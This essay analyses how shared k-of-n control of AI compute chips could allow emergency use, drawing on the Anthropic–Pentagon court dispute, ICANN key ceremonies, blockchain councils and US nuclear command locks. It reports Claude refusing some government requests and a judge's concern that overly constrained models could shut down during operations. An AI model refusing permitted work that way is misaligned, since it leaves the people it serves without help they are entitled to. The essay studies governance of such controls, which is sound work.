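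Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever. The majority also accepted Hegseth's "clean break" because examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

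The majority held that any error over notice was harmless, meaning it made no difference to the result. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had now made its case and lost, so it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

Lin had rejected a similar argument because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more before deciding. Her reasoning is more convincing on this point. By the time Anthropic could respond, Hegseth had publicly committed himself to the decision and was defending it in court, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done in February with an open mind.

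The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, so the two courts could disagree about the designations without contradicting each other on what that law means. Their views on urgency are harder to reconcile, because they were judging the same officials' conduct in the same week and both had to decide whether the Constitution required notice first.

Henderson also thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. The law's list of risks includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so in her view "manipulate" must also refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking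 for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

For emergency overrides, the ruling on harmless error matters more than the meaning of "manipulate". If a hearing afterwards makes up for the lack of one beforehand, an official risks little by exaggerating the urgency. In this case the later hearing was also before Hegseth, who had claimed the urgency. An override for AI compute could avoid that weakness if it ended unless an independent body ratified each use afterwards.

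The courts were independent but slow compared with a computer. Lin's temporary order blocking the government's actions came 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast for a lawsuit, but a president who had seized ten thousand chips under a false claim of emergency could do a great deal in that time. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the appeals court's came after nearly seven.

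### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, it also argues that the court's precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to skip it, and that an American company has now received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, and other former national security officials urged the court to take the case.

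The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the section 4713 designation stands. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The law on how much urgency the government must show could still change in either court.

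### A contract is not a key

The comparison with keyholders is weakest on the technology, because Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in service. If missiles had been on their way, an officer could have used Claude immediately and left any contract dispute for later. Under a k-of-n system built into the chips, an officer without enough signatures could not start the job.

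This difference makes some of the Pentagon's fears more relevant to keyholders than they were to Anthropic. Michael was wrong that the company could cut off Claude during an operation. But keyholders could stop a chip by declining to renew its operating licence, so a defence ministry would have better grounds for objecting to their power than the Pentagon had for reacting so strongly to Anthropic.

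Claude did have one technical limit, its own trained behaviour. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. But changing how a model behaves means training a replacement, which the Pentagon would then have to test. So even if Amodei had answered the phone during an attack and waived the contract, he could not have quickly changed a model that refused to help. An override for compute would not solve this problem either, because it would start the chips without changing how the model on them behaves.

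Anthropic was also a single private supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others to choose from. Keyholders who controlled all the largest data centres would leave the government with no alternative. But much of the administration's anger was about who was setting the limits. Hegseth said the fate of the armed forces was a matter for the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". That complaint has less force against judges and legislators whom Congress has chosen as keyholders. As Albergotti notes, the legal publication Lawfare argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI rather than leave a defence secretary and a start-up to haggle over them. Nobody knows whether the Pentagon would have accepted the same two restrictions from Congress.

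### Exceptions agreed beforehand

The most useful part of Anthropic's approach for keyholders to copy is its exception for missile defence. If the contract allows the military to use Claude to intercept missiles, nobody has to call for permission during an attack. Keyholders could do the same through pre-authorised use, approving a class of work before any emergency. A written answer would also have prevented much of this dispute, since the two sides were still arguing months later about what Amodei had said in a meeting.

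Yet offering an exception did not settle the dispute. Amodei repeated to Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence, and Hegseth issued his ultimatum anyway. The Pentagon objected to having a list of exceptions at all, and the appeals court's sympathy for a "clean break" suggests that some judges will understand why. Agreeing exceptions in advance can remove much of the delay in emergencies that people foresee, but it will not satisfy a government that objects to anyone else having a say.

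Such a government might demand a broad override, or it might put pressure on the keyholders. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and by the next evening it had lost access to federal work and, on paper, to every company that supplied the military. It estimated the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. An independent auditor that held one of the nine keys and relied on government contracts could face the same treatment, and might approve a doubtful request to avoid it.

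## How much of the delay can be removed in advance?

Keyholders can make many emergency decisions before the emergency. They can approve foreseeable work, sign licences for later use, or let existing licences renew by default. They can also stay on call for situations nobody foresaw. Each of these measures makes the system faster but somewhat easier to abuse, and if done carelessly, can be about as dangerous as an override.

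### Approving the work beforehand

The missile-defence exception that Anthropic offered was a contract term authorising a use in advance. Keyholders could similarly prepare for an attack on the power grid by licensing one named model in advance to run on up to ten thousand chips and search the electricity companies' control software for flaws.

The chips could enforce only part of that licence. Petrie and colleagues describe rules about things hardware can measure, such as how much computation a job uses, or which approved machines may run a given model and with what safeguards. But no chip can detect whether the software it is searching belongs to a power company or to the army. Inspectors at the data centre would have to check that, or auditors would have to read the logs afterwards.

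Vague wording is therefore the main danger. A licence for "national cyber defence" would give a president nearly the same power as a government key, without the need to declare an emergency. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules. A permission that nobody can withdraw would protect a hospital from keyholders who turned against it, but it would also protect anyone who seized the hospital's data centre.

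Expiry dates limit the risk, but an emergency can come after the authority to act has expired. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, give an example from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as software on blockchains. Its developers could pause each trading pool only for a fixed period. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools, but the period had run out for some older ones and nobody could stop the theft there. Keyholders would have to review each pre-authorised use before it lapsed, even if nobody had needed it for years.

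An emergency user needs free chips as well as permission, which is why the US plan for a computing reserve called for 20% spare capacity. A data centre could go further and keep a fixed number of chips licensed and loaded with the approved model, which would save the time needed for approval and for setting up the job. If someone seized the reserve, its size would limit the damage, but they could use the chips without any keyholder's approval until the licence ran out.

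### Licences signed ahead

Keyholders can also sign licences months early and store them. The Domain Name System, which turns a name such as wikipedia.org into a network address, already relies on signatures made this way. Digital signatures let computers check that the address is genuine, and those signatures depend on one master key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure hardware inside locked safes at two sites in the United States.

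About every three months, ICANN's staff and independent keyholders from around the world meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony". At least three keyholders must attend. They use the master key to sign the working keys for the next quarter. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), they divide the quarter into nine slots of about ten days. Each slot's signatures have a start and an expiry date, and overlap with the next slot's by at least five days.

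This buffer was needed in 2020. ICANN (2020) had planned the ceremony for 12 February, but a safe would not open, and a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). The ceremony took place on the 15th, according to the official record, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). The signatures were for April to June, so the delay did no harm.

In 2020, the pandemic stopped keyholders from travelling. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks four options: the usual ceremony, one with only US-based keyholders, one run by staff in Los Angeles and, as a last resort, no new signatures. Under the last option, checks would have begun to fail in July, with a high risk of widespread outages.

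On 23 April seven people met in the secure building while the others took part remotely, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Kühne records that four keyholders had passed their credentials to staff who acted as their surrogates. The group produced nine months of signatures instead of three, to avoid holding another ceremony that year.

Both changes reduced security somewhat. A ceremony needs three keyholders, and ICANN's staff now held the credentials of four, so they could have formed a quorum without any outsider. ICANN accepted that a staff-run ceremony might weaken trust and tried to compensate with an outside auditor, a live broadcast and a way for remote participants to object. It also stored the extra signatures and released them on the normal schedule. On 16 November, almost seven months after the ceremony, Pavez, who managed the keys,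 sent the last batch to Verisign, which maintains the root zone, the top level of the naming system (Pavez, 2020).

Licences for AI compute would be more dangerous to store than signatures from a root key ceremony. Each signature only authenticates particular keys during a particular ten-day slot. A stored licence would let its holder run thousands of chips, so whoever kept the unused licences would have something close to a government key. Keyholders could reduce this risk by giving different bodies licences for different weeks.

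Petrie's chip design also rules out the simplest version, because each licence is valid only for a random number that the chip generates. Keyholders could collect these numbers and sign for them beforehand. But if the chip generated new numbers after a power cut, the stored licence would stop working when the operator needed it most. A licence tied to dates would avoid this, provided that the chip had a clock its owner could not turn back.

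### Licences that renew by default

For a system already in service, keyholders could let the licence renew automatically every few days unless they object. This would prevent a hospital from losing its AI because five keyholders forgot to sign.

Renewing access unless keyholders object makes abuse easier, because silence counts as consent. If five of the nine keyholders had to object to stop a renewal, a president who was misusing the chips would need five to stay silent, whereas the normal rule would require five to sign. Silence is much easier to get, because keyholders who are asleep, unreachable or frightened count toward the five. If a single objection were enough, abuse would be easier to stop, but any one keyholder could also cut off the hospital.

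Because a chip's owner can block an "off" signal, the chip must still wait for a fresh signature each time. Default renewal would therefore need a machine that keeps signing until keyholders tell it to stop, and anyone who took over that machine could keep the chips running. A safer alternative is to adjust the length of the licence. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months, and that rule-makers be able to change the interval. If keyholders had a similar power over licences, they could extend them as a storm approached, while everyone was still reachable.

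### Keyholders on call

Some requests will still be new, and for those the keyholders must be available at any hour. Their chance of success depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose that each of nine keyholders answers within 15 minutes with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that at least k of them answer is

P(at least k) = Σ C(9, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from nine. The same formula gives the chance that someone could coerce at least k keyholders into signing, if p is the chance that each one gives in. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI compute.

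| Rule | Enough answer on a normal day (p = 0.8) | Enough answer in an outage (p = 0.5) | Enough give in to coercion (p = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7-of-9 | 74% | 9% | 0.03% |
| 5-of-9 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 3-of-9 | 99.97% | 91% | 26% |
| 5-of-9 with deputies | Over 99.9% | 95% | 19% |

An emergency rule that accepted three signatures instead of five would raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points on a normal day, but from 50% to 91% in an outage. It would also raise the chance of successful coercion from about 2% to 26%, and a threshold of two would raise it to 56%. The lower threshold is useful mainly when communications fail, and someone planning a power grab could cause such a failure or fake one.

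In this example, adding deputies works better than requiring only three signatures. Suppose each keyholder has a deputy who can use the same key and is equally likely to answer. In the outage, a key is unavailable only if neither person can be reached, so each key is available 75% of the time and the five-signature rule works 95% of the time. But a coercer can now target either of two people for each key. The chance of getting any one key rises from 20% to 36%, and the chance of getting five rises from 2% to 19%. That is still lower than the risk under the three-signature rule, which also works less often in the outage.

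On-call keyholders who must sign within 15 minutes need to keep their keys nearby, where a thief can reach them more easily than in ICANN's safes. They also have to judge the request in that time. The table counts people who answer the phone, but some of them may reasonably want to know more before they sign.

### Keyholders who fail together

These calculations assume that the keyholders are independent of one another, which is a poor assumption about both availability and coercion. In the extreme case, either all nine answer or none does, and either all nine give in to coercion or none does, so the threshold makes no difference. Five signatures would be available 80% of the time on a normal day instead of 98%, and a coercer would get them 20% of the time instead of 2%. Other results would improve. Seven keyholders would answer in 50% of outages instead of 9%, and the risk of coercion under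 the three-signature rule would fall from 26% to 20%.

The pandemic showed how a single event can make many keyholders unavailable at once. ICANN had chosen keyholders from around the world to make collusion harder, so closed borders affected most of them. Damas writes that people involved in the ceremonies had long worried that war or other turmoil might lead the United States to close its borders, but nobody had expected a virus to do so.

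Thieves have also defeated systems that require several signatures. In February 2025 attackers took more than $1 billion from such a system at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Investigators, including samczsun in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, found that the wallet was running new, unverified software in place of the verified version. Adding signers gives little protection if they all rely on the same screen to see what they are signing. Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports that the security company TRM Labs lists the compromise of signers among the attacks behind the largest cryptocurrency losses of 2023–2025.

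For AI compute, the government is the most likely common cause of failure among keyholders, because it might pay several of their salaries or be able to dismiss them. Deputies chosen from the same offices would add little protection, because one threat could reach both a keyholder and their deputy. But some links between keyholders would help, because a national attack might bring all of them to their phones, and one who came under pressure could warn the rest.

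### How fast blockchain councils act

The best recent evidence on response times comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger, usually of digital money, that many computers maintain under fixed software rules. Some blockchain networks have a security council that can change the software in an emergency. L2BEAT, which monitors these networks, expects a proper council to have at least eight members. The council of Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has 12 members, and nine must sign an emergency change.

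Arbitrum's council used its powers at least four times between April and October 2026. The first followed a $292 million theft from a service called KelpDAO, which BitPinas' *Arbitrum Freezes $70M from KelpDAO Exploit, Intercepting North Korean Hackers* (2026) dates to 18 April. The council froze about $71 million of the money, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), but only late on 20 April. One member, Griff Green, described "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate". Nine of the 12 members voted in favour, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, so one more refusal would have blocked the freeze.

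In May the council repaired a flaw in the network's voting system. The timeline in its notice of 24 May, Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), shows that members learned of the flaw at 00:24 on 22 May, had a repair ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May, and had signed and carried it out by 18:50. An override that removed only the signatures would have saved 40 minutes out of more than 66 hours. The council had little reason to hurry, because any attack would have spent seven days in a queue where members could cancel it, but preparing a technical response takes time whoever authorises it.

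According to 채 (2026), *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*, the council took the third action on 2 October, when it stopped users from activating new programs of one type because of concern about AI-assisted attacks. Existing programs kept working.

The council moved much faster later that month, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) dates the start to 20:05 UTC on 29 October. Roughly four hours later, the council froze about $30 million on Arbitrum, probably saving time by using the same technique as in April. Tether and Circle, which can each freeze their own digital dollars without asking anyone, had stopped about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft. The need for nine signatures may account for some of the difference of more than three hours, but the council also had to alter software, while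 the companies only had to block addresses.

Elem and Talmon found a similar pattern across many networks. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and excluded those that no emergency power could have stopped, such as the collapse of a badly designed currency. That left 601 technical attacks with losses of $9.6 billion. They counted 130 uses of emergency powers and checked the timing and outcome of 52. Fixed groups of keyholders, including some with only one key, typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and public votes took days or weeks.

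The fastest responders were not the most successful. Councils averaged a containment rate of 54%, against 38% for the fixed groups, but Elem and Talmon had only nine council cases, and the two kinds of body may have faced different attacks. The rate was 88% in the five cases decided by vote, but this reflects recovery afterwards more than stopping an attack quickly. In two of those cases, others had frozen the money before the vote. Nobody has time to respond to an attack that finishes in a single transaction.

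Elem and Talmon also propose a way to compare designs. For an emergency mechanism m and possible attacks h, they define

Expected cost(m) = C(m) + Σ Pr(h) · [T(m) · R(h) + B(m)]

Here C is the standing cost of concentrating power, Pr(h) is the probability of the attack, T is the time needed to contain it, R is the damage per hour and B is the disruption that the response causes. The formula is useful for AI compute because it counts C even if no emergency ever comes, and a government key is open to theft or abuse every day. But T · R is accurate only if losses grow steadily, so it does not fit a missile attack. C is also very hard to measure. Elem and Talmon estimated it partly from the tone of online posts about past interventions, and they advise designers to treat it as an aid to thinking. For AI compute, C would have to include the risk of a power grab, which has no market price.

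Freezing stolen money is also closer to an emergency stop than to an override, and a mistaken freeze is easier to reverse than a mistaken AI job. So AI keyholders would have reason to take longer than the blockchain councils did.

However, the power behind Arbitrum's freezes goes far beyond halting activity. The notice of the April freeze, Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains that members briefly installed software that could impersonate an account's owner, used it to move the thief's money, and then restored the original version. One reader replied that nothing limits this technique to recovering stolen funds, and others asked for published rules on when the council may use it. Brooks's *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about the October freeze.

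Arbitrum requires a wider vote before anyone can move the frozen money again. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance asked for its funds back on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, including two weeks of formal voting and about 18 more days before the transfer. The vote had reached the required turnout by December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Nine people could stop the money within hours, but releasing it takes about seven weeks. An emergency AI job would need keyholders to approve it as quickly as these councils can block a transfer.

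## How did nuclear weapons control handle the same conflict?

Governments have faced a similar conflict over nuclear weapons since the 1940s, because controls that prevent unauthorized use may also keep an authorized person from using a weapon in time. The American record is the most useful because declassified documents show what presidents and commanders feared and how they tried to solve the problem.

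### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this conflict the "always/never dilemma". He explained in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), his testimony to a US Senate committee, that nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy who thought a first strike could disable them would have reason to launch one. But they must never go off by accident or without proper authority, because a single explosion could lead to a war that threatens civilisation. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If more officers can fire the weapons, a surprise attack is less likely to disable the arsenal, but a confused or disobedient officer is more likely to use it.

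For AI compute, "always" means that the chips start when attackers are shutting down the power grid, and "never" means that they don't start for a power grab. An emergency override serves the first aim and k-of-n approval serves the second. "Always" matters less for compute than for nuclear weapons, because doubt about whether missiles will fire can provoke an attack, whereas slow keyholders are unlikely to be why someone attacks a power grid. That could change if armed forces come to depend on AI that keyholders license.

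### Coded locks and the two-person rule

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inert until someone enters the right code, so a thief or mutinous officer who takes the weapon cannot arm it. The two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near a weapon or its controls, according to Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton. Maggelet (2019), who worked on coded locks in Europe during the Cold War, writes in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* that launching a Minuteman, a long-range missile based in underground silos, takes four officers at two separate sites.

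The two-person rule resembles k-of-n approval, but launch officers have a narrower job than keyholders would. They check that an order came from the president and are trained to refuse an illegal one, but they aren't asked to judge whether it is wise. They also belong to the same chain of command, so requiring two or four of them guards against one disturbed or disloyal officer but not against the president who commands them.

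The push for coded locks came from Congress. In late 1960, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and found that American custody of the nuclear weapons there was often only a formality. Chairman Chet Holifield later recalled at a closed hearing their fear that rebels in an allied country might seize some weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). A scientific consultant on the tour suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

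In a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes that locks on the weapons could serve. They could stop a deranged individual, meet legal and political demands for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against individuals and would deter troops. He did not think they could fully prevent the use of a stolen weapon unless engineers also found a way to make it destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock.

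On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which was to put locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

Locks of this kind protect a weapon only until the president releases the codes. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch therefore grows after a first limited strike, when leaders most need control. An override for compute could create a similar problem if using it once unlocked every data centre instead of only the chips needed for one job.

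### Why commanders resisted

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee in September 1962 that locks were useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that hurriedly adding locks to weapons that only Americans could reach might leave US forces "disarmed in effect". Entering the code would take little time, but troops might not receive it, because a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the code or cut its communication lines. The committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Even Holifield, who wanted locks on weapons in allied countries, thought that locks on American ships might cause needless delay.

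Wiesner had already suggested a way to meet this objection. Officials could keep the code at any level of command, and if necessary could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock. That officer could also use it without authorization almost as easily as before, though the lock would still protect it from a thief who didn't have the code. The lock's protection depended on who officials chose to hold the code, which nobody could tell by inspecting the weapon.

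Locks spread most slowly where commanders saw the least risk of theft and the greatest risk of losing contact. In March 1963 the White House gave the NATO programme the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). That August the Department of Defense put off a decision about Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Minuteman crews did not need an unlock code from outside until 1977. The navy finished fitting coded controls to its submarine missiles only in 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

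### Permission given in advance

President Eisenhower had handled the risk of delay differently, by letting commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send the president's launch order to the forces. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to strike, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had.

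That year Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. US war plans came to include thousands of such weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2010). In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled long-range bombers and missiles.

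Declassified instructions edited by Burr (2001) for the National Security Archive show how Eisenhower tried to limit commanders' use of nuclear weapons without his approval. A commander could act only in response to a major attack, such as missiles fired at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on major American forces abroad, and only if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. A 1957 draft, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

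Eisenhower worried that officers might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want the top commanders to pass it down without his approval. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would hear of the instructions and restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower relied on secrecy to prevent this. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

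Despite this care, the instructions for responding to attacks on American forces abroad did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-led troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone.

In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's predelegation instructions unchanged, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that by January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out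 attack. McNamara wanted only the president to decide on retaliation. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

By 1968 the instructions called for commanders to respond almost automatically if the president died or disappeared during an attack, by launching a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China (Burr, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, 2012). They were to do this regardless of which country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. That October, President Johnson's national security adviser told him, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed. Johnson instead allowed a limited strike on the country responsible, and ruled that commanders should answer a conventional attack with conventional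 weapons.

The last known advance permission, which let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under tight restrictions, appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". By then, better warning systems and communications had also made it safer to give up the practice. Much of the later record is still secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that some such permission remains.

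There is no public record of a commander using this authority, but that is weak evidence that it was safe, because the attacks it was meant for never happened. The drafting history is more informative. A president who edited the text himself still approved an ambiguous trigger, and his successors kept a plan that their own advisers called dangerous when they reviewed it. Keyholders who pre-authorise uses of compute could make similar mistakes, but they would not have to keep the terms secret from everyone who might notice the mistakes.

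### British submarines

Britain still relies on advance instructions for its missile submarines. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board. Firing the missiles requires several members of the crew but no code from shore, whereas American submarines cannot launch without one. On British submarines, discipline and the presence of other officers prevent misuse.

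The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the government's chief scientific adviser had proposed coded locks for British weapons in 1966, and that the Royal Navy had argued that its officers could be trusted. Britain's choice to go without the locks has a practical justification, since a code held in London would be lost if the city were destroyed. But trusting officers to obey the government does not protect a country from abuse by that government, which shared control of compute is meant to prevent.

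### The dispute over the zero codes

In the best-known story about a military user defeating its own lock, the Strategic Air Command set the secret code for Minuteman missiles to 00000000. Blair (2004) tells it in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, where he describes asking McNamara about the locks, which McNamara believed he had installed in the 1960s. IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes* reports Blair's explanation that the command worried less about unauthorised launches than about launching quickly when the order came.

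The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014, after the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Air Force's statement that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair replied in 2015 with extracts from military documents. A launch manual from 1973 shows a panel with eight dials and says crews should normally keep them all at zero. The launch checklist told a crew member to turn a switch on that panel but had no step for entering a code. The Strategic Air Command replaced the panels in 1977, and the manual of March 1978 told crews to enter an unlock code before turning the switch. The code would now arrive with the order to fire. The command's history for 1977 says the change removed the launch centre's "independent launch capability".

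Maggelet calls the story a myth and points out that the panel has only six code wheels. He may be describing the later panel, because the 1978 manual gives its normal setting as the same pair of characters repeated six times. His stronger objection is that a launch still took four officers at two sites, so the zeros did not let one person start a war.

The documents make it very likely that crews needed no secret code from outside before 1977. They show the dials at zero in normal conditions, and the missing checklist step supports Blair's recollection that the dials stayed there during a launch. The Air Force's denial could be literally true if the Air Force did not consider the zeros a code, but the denial does not explain why the command had to remove an independent launch capability in 1977.

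The motive is less certain, because Blair's account is the main evidence that officers chose the zeros to avoid delay. Nobody may ever have ordered a working lock for Minuteman, and the Pentagon was still putting off that decision in August 1963. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied these locks, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused two devices. A permissive action link is part of the warhead, while the Minuteman panel controlled the missile. Bellovin adds that the locks were meant to protect weapons from capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That goes too far for the programme as a whole, since Wiesner's memo lists unauthorised use by American forces as one of the dangers. But Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros either, given how much the Pentagon worried that a lock might fail when needed.

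Blair gives a second example of quiet weakening. He says that Minuteman crews had long slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored the practice. The command later wanted fewer crews to save money, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap. It needed the new panels to stop the officer who was awake from launching without authorisation. The command's history confirms this reason for the change, but the claim about earlier sleeping rests on Blair's account.

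Feaver describes a more general pattern, the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior officials restrict their subordinates, even to the point of stopping them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds. Reviews of nuclear command have found such workarounds, including some that senior officials did not know about or understand. This makes it plausible that users will quietly weaken a lock they find too slow, though the zeros alone do not prove it.

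McNamara's mistake is a problem for oversight whatever caused it. He ran the Pentagon for seven years and still wrongly believed that the crews had a safeguard. An inspector of AI compute could likewise confirm that every chip requires five signatures but miss that five keyholders had left their signing devices with one official. ICANN's keyholders handed their credentials to staff in 2020, but did so openly and with an outside auditor. Inspectors would need to find out who actually signs and test the procedure without warning.

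### A lock that does not bind the president

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the most important point, because shared control of compute would have to restrain the president as well, and nuclear controls do not. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and no cabinet member can curb that authority, as Jacobson noted in *Q&A* (2018). The codes protect the president's control from subordinates and thieves.

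Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman later said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Speed did not become the main argument for leaving the decision to one person until later.

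The closest nuclear parallel to an independent keyholder is an ally whose consent is required. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. An American law ended that arrangement in 1946, and Truman repeatedly refused British requests for a new commitment. Later agreements promised consultation but allowed exceptions. A 1952 understanding made the use of British bases a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", and in 1962 the United States and Britain told NATO that they would consult it "if time permits". In each case, the government that wanted to act would decide whether there was time.

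Other proposals would restrain the president more directly. Some experts want cabinet officials to certify certain launch orders, while others want Congress to define when the president must consult it first. Feaver warned that both raise constitutional questions. As of 2025 the president still had sole authority to order a launch, so the United States has never tested whether such a restraint would work in a nuclear crisis.

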